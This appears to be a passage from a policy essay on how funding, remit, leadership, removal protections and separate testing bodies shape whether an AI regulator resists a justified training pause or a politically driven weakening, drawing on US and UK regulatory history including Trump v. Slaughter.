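Before 2002 the accounting profession largely supervised itself, under a Public Oversight Board that it funded. In 2000 the SEC asked the board to review whether audit firms were following the rules on independence from their clients, and the profession refused to pay for the reviews. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them. Most of its money comes from a fee on the companies whose accounts the firms audit, divided among them according to market value. If an audit firm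 closed, its clients would hire another auditor and keep paying the fee.

Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once the new board had begun inspecting auditors, which suggests that they trusted the accounts more. The study doesn't show that the funding caused this, because Congress also made inspections compulsory. The funding didn't prevent other kinds of influence either. KPMG hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, for which the SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

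The board still cared about its own survival. When the House voted in 2025 to merge it into the SEC, the board's chair, Erica Williams, objected publicly. The Senate dropped the provision, and Williams left that July at the request of the SEC's new chair.

A similar scheme for AI would charge the businesses that build products on frontier models. These businesses would keep using existing models during a pause on training, so they would keep paying. Under a flat levy, the hypothetical AI office described earlier would lose $8 million of its $28 million industry income if two developers gave up. With 2,000 businesses paying an average of $14,000 instead, the office would lose only $1.4 million if 100 of them closed. But it would have to collect many small payments from firms that have no control over how developers behave, and those firms might lobby against a pause because they want better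 models.

Funding a regulator from general taxation ends its dependence on industry, but makes it easy for legislators to punish it by cutting its budget. Congress tried to avoid this problem by letting the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a fixed cap. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. The next year Congress cut the cap from 12% of a measure of the Fed's expenses to 6.5%, which shows that a majority can still reduce protected funding.

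### A remit across many industries

Britain's Health and Safety Executive enforces safety in workplaces such as factories, farms, building sites and chemical plants. It handed over railway safety to the rail regulator in 2006, nuclear safety to a separate statutory body in 2014, and the safety of high-rise buildings to a new regulator in January 2026. It carried on after each transfer because most of its work was in other fields.

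The Health and Safety Executive even helped with the transfer of nuclear regulation to a separate body. In 2011 it set up the Office for Nuclear Regulation as a unit within itself, three years before the office became independent by law. One reason for the change was that the executive had struggled to recruit nuclear inspectors on its ordinary pay scales. This illustrates a drawback of a broad remit, since a small specialist field has to compete with the agency's other work and its needs may not fit the agency's usual rules.

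The Health and Safety Executive had more trouble with high-rise buildings, which Parliament added to its remit after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people. By 2025, many developers were waiting far longer than the 12-week target for permission to build. Poor applications and an unfamiliar system caused some of the delay, so distraction at the executive cannot explain all of it.

British ministers have mostly relied on existing regulators with broad remits, such as Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, to oversee AI. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, defended this approach in a June 2026 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. He opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing ones to apply common principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation. These regulators would lose almost nothing if frontier training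 were paused.

Regulators might also fail to notice that a reform is needed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) cites a 2022 Alan Turing Institute finding that regulators lacked AI expertise, coordinated poorly and were short of resources. It adds that the UK's approach covers how people use AI but not how developers build it. Lord Holmes's private bill would create a statutory AI Authority to coordinate the regulators, look for gaps and monitor systemic risks (Holmes, 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*). The authority would watch for the need for reform, but AI would be its only subject, so it would have more to lose from changes to its remit than the regulators it coordinated.

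### Leaders appointed to carry out a reform

A president or minister who expects an agency to resist reform can appoint a leader who won't. A 1991 study by the political scientists Dan Wood and Richard Waterman tracked the work of seven US agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan years. All seven responded to political pressure, and appointments changed their work more than budgets, new laws or reorganisations did. Alfred Kahn's appointment to the Civil Aeronautics Board helped to produce airline deregulation, a reform that most economists admire.

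Politicians can also use appointments to make an agency do less. Reagan appointed Anne Gorsuch to run the Environmental Protection Agency in 1981. She favoured large budget cuts, and the number of enforcement cases the agency sent to the Justice Department fell sharply that year. She resigned in March 1983, after Congress investigated the agency's handling of toxic waste and the House held her in contempt. By then, the agency had spent two years enforcing less than the law allowed.

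Carrying out a reform is hard to distinguish from political control, because a new leader can change an agency's priorities while its legal duties stay the same. In January 2025 British ministers replaced Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority. According to Ritchie and colleagues, this followed a judgement that the authority's plans for promoting growth were insufficient. Parliament had not given the authority a new duty to promote growth. Ministers answer to voters for economic growth and may reasonably want a regulator to take growth seriously, but other regulators will have noticed what happened to Bokkerink. Adding the duty by law would have let Parliament debate it first.

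### Trump v. Slaughter

American commissions used to have some protection against this. Their members served fixed terms, and under many statutes the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued over her dismissal.

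In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026 by six votes to three, the US Supreme Court ruled against Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed FTC commissioner. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss those who exercise it for him. The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal at will.

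The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) treats the ruling as covering other commissions, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Communications Commission. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the court ruled only on the FTC, though similar protections at dozens of agencies are now legally vulnerable. On the same day, the court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors. It did not settle to what extent the president can dismiss more junior officials, and its reasoning may also affect civil servants.

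The law firm Morgan Lewis predicts in *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026) that agency policy and enforcement will follow the White House's priorities more closely and more quickly. The Supreme Court ruling is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on agency resistance.

The likely effect depends on who wants the reform. Commissioners have a new reason to keep quiet about a reform the president supports and to obstruct one that Congress passed against his wishes. On the earlier 0-to-10 scale of strictness, the legislature's ideal was 3, the president's was 7, and the statute set the policy at 4. Suppose a commission's ideal is 5. If the president can't dismiss its members, it can settle at 5, and he will veto any bill to lower that. If he can replace them, he can get the policy moved to 7 and veto any bill to move it back. The gap between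 statute and practice then grows from one point to three. If the commission's ideal is 9, as in the original example, the power to dismiss changes nothing, because the commission already stops at 7.

The ruling should also weaken the friendly congressional committees that protect some agencies. The majority, quoting an earlier opinion, wrote that freedom from the president often leads to "increased subservience to congressional direction". Commissioners whom the White House can fire at will have less to gain from pleasing a committee chair.

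The risk of dismissal doesn't silence every regulator, however. Even before the ruling, the president could remove the head of the OCC by giving the Senate his reasons, but John Dugan, who then held the post, still criticised the Obama administration's plan for a consumer agency in 2009. A president may also tolerate an objection because dismissing the regulator would draw more attention to it.

Congress has other ways to slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it could require a minimum number of commission members to be present, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to change a rule, the three members from the president's party couldn't weaken it alone, or tighten it alone in an emergency. The service warns that such rules could leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

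### Terms for staff, duties and open cases

When legislators close or split an agency, they can promise that its staff will keep their jobs, somebody will do its work, and its investigations won't lapse. These promises address the more sympathetic objections to a transfer, which makes the selfish ones easier to spot.

The Dodd-Frank Act closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, whose conduct had given Congress good reason to do so, and set terms for transferring its work and staff. The OCC took over supervision of federal thrifts, the FDIC of state-chartered thrifts, and the Federal Reserve of the companies that owned thrifts. For 30 months after the transfer, with some exceptions, the new employers couldn't dismiss transferred staff or move them to another part of the country against their will. Lawsuits and enforcement orders continued, with the new regulator replacing the old one. Congress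 also kept the thrift charter and required the OCC to have a deputy comptroller for thrifts, which gave the industry some assurance that a regulator of national banks wouldn't neglect it.

Three inspectors general reviewed the joint plan that the agencies had to send Congress. In March 2011 they found that it omitted the 30-month protection, and the agencies amended it. Their later reports found that the transfer broadly followed the law. The protection started only on the day of transfer, so it did little for staff who were worried about the move during the preceding year. About 770 people transferred in July 2011, most of them to the OCC. The thrift regulator had employed roughly 1,000 two years earlier, so many seem to have left before the protection took effect, though some may have joined the new consumer bureau.

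Britain's Financial Services Authority had longer to prepare for its breakup, which the chancellor, George Osborne, announced in June 2010. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, had already said he was leaving, but Osborne persuaded him to stay and become the first head of the new prudential regulator, which would check whether banks and insurers were financially sound. Dunleavy's theory predicts that such an offer will soften a senior official's resistance, and the authority did cooperate. In April 2012, a year before the law required it, the authority divided its supervisors into two groups to match the planned regulators. Sants resigned that summer, before the new regulator was set up.

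On 1 April 2013 the staff of the Financial Services Authority moved to the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which was then part of the Bank of England group. Open investigations moved too, and that autumn the Financial Conduct Authority fined the broker ICAP and the Dutch bank Rabobank for manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate, in cases that the Financial Services Authority had begun.

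The split was orderly, but the two successors together asked the industry for about 15% more in their first year than the old authority had in its last. Banks and insurers also now had two supervisors to deal with. In 2014 the National Audit Office drew attention to staff turnover at the new regulators, though private firms were also competing for the same people.

Neither case proves that good terms reduce resistance, because both agencies had lost most of their political support after the financial crisis and had little hope of stopping the change. Good terms can also preserve what the reformers disliked, since examiners who had been too lenient with thrifts could take their habits to the OCC with 30 months of job security. Retraining might help, but a blanket guarantee makes it hard to replace people quickly.

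For a small AI office, the promise to staff about their jobs probably matters most, because its evaluators may leave rather than wait a year to learn who will employ them.

### Separating testing from enforcement

An agency that only tests and advises has no rules to defend. The European Food Safety Authority, which the EU set up in 2002 after several food scares, assesses risks and leaves decisions to the European Commission and national governments. In 2013 it found that three insecticides endangered bees, and the EU restricted them that year and banned their outdoor use in 2018. It also found no safety reason to stop farmers from growing a genetically modified maize known as 1507, but the EU has never allowed them to grow it. The authority keeps its budget and its work whether or not the EU restricts a product, so outsiders have less reason to suspect its conclusions, although politicians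 can ignore them.

Britain is debating whether its AI Security Institute should remain advisory. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants it to become an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards on frontier developers. The institute already has the experts, and a separate regulator would have to compete with it for more of them. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and those rules would need a body to enforce them.

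Ritchie and colleagues agree that Britain needs a regulator and that developers should have duties on safety, cybersecurity and transparency, but they lean towards keeping the institute separate from the regulator. The institute would advise the regulator much as the National Cyber Security Centre advises other regulators. Developers might cooperate less with testers who could fine them, and the Trump administration might treat British regulation of American models as overreach.

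Ministers have been cautious about giving the AI Security Institute statutory powers. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get them, the government replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The government repeated that view in October, when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions.

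The institute's dependence on goodwill became much clearer in September 2026. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. That month the institute wrote that Anthropic had said nobody outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

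This episode weakens the argument that staying out of regulation secures access, since the institute had no regulatory powers and still faced the threat of losing access. A British regulator might not have done better, however. It could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but the companies would then have to choose between two governments, and Britain is the smaller market.

The government may be moving towards a compromise. In October it announced AI security plans, including possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). By 24 October the government had tabled a clause for the bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith,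 2026) describes it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If ministers held that power and the AI Security Institute did the testing, the testers would have legal backing without having to punish anyone. But ministers would decide when to use the power, and they want AI companies to invest in Britain.

In the United States, separating testing from regulation now has a constitutional advantage. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left room for an agency that exercises "no part of the executive power" to fall outside the president's power of removal. Licensing auditors or suspending a model would almost certainly count as executive power, but testing models and publishing the results might not. Congress could therefore try to protect the director of a purely scientific AI body from dismissal during their term, though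 it would probably have to move the body out of the Commerce Department first. Nobody can be sure this would work, because the court declined to define the limits of executive power. In 2025, before the ruling, President Trump dismissed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which also lacks regulatory powers.

### One AI office, two reforms

An AI office that reviews frontier models and enforces safety rules should accept a pause on training if legislators propose it because of strong evidence that developers can't control their newest models. It should resist a law that would end most of its reviews if developers and their political allies press for one without any evidence that the reviews are unnecessary.

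| Design | Justified pause | Politically driven weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for each model | Harms; the office loses income and argues against the pause | Helps a little; legislators can't easily starve the office, but fewer reviews mean fewer fees |
| Annual appropriation | Helps; the office's income doesn't depend on new models | Harms; legislators can threaten its budget |
| Levy on businesses that use AI | Helps; most of them keep paying | Helps, until legislators change the levy |
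| Broad remit | Helps; most of the agency's work continues | Harms; its leaders may give up AI to protect the rest |
| Head whom the president can dismiss | Helps if the president wants the pause | Harms if the president wants the weakening |
| Head with a protected term | Harms if the head opposes the pause | Helps if the head values the reviews |
| Four votes out of five to change a rule | Harms; two members can stop a pause that needs new rules | Helps; two members can save the existing rules |
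| Guarantees for staff and open cases | Helps; reviewers don't fear for their jobs | Mixed; investigations survive, but staff have less reason to fight |
| Separate testers who may publish | Helps; the evidence comes from people with no rules to defend | Helps; voters can see which risks the law ignores |

Protected terms and special majorities make any change harder, good or bad. A funding levy and separate testers can help with both reforms. They remove a bad reason for opposing the pause while leaving intact a good one for opposing the weakening.

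A protection that helps an office defeat harmful reforms can still leave the public worse off if it also helps the office defeat justified ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next reform has a 40% chance of being a justified pause and a 60% chance of being a harmful weakening. Blocking the pause would do 100 units of harm, and letting the weakening through would do 50. A protection that makes the office 30 percentage points more likely to defeat either reform prevents an expected 0.6 × 0.3 × 50 = 9 units of harm but causes 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12, so the public is worse off. If it made the office only 10 points more likely to defeat the pause, it would cause 4 units and still prevent 9, so the public would be better off.

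This calculation leaves out another benefit of protection. Jamison (2026), in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, argues that independent regulators reassure investors, who would otherwise fear that politicians will change the rules once the money is spent. Where independence weakens, he suggests clearer statutes, stricter procedures and rules that nobody can alter for a fixed period. A two-year freeze on the office's safety rules would stop anyone from suddenly weakening them. It could also delay a justified pause, unless the rules already let the office stop training when it found a specified danger.

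Legislators could write that trigger before anyone knows which company it will affect. They would have to define the danger well enough for testers to recognise it, and developers would dispute the definition. The trigger would also need political support that may not exist. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government has said it won't back a proposed ban on developing superintelligent AI, though it is considering narrower measures.

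Separate testers help with both reforms only if they can publish their findings. The US centre stopped publishing in 2026 on instructions from the White House. A legal duty to publish, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker, would make such an instruction unlawful. It would also require the testers to publish findings that embarrassed the office or suggested that a pause had gone on too long.
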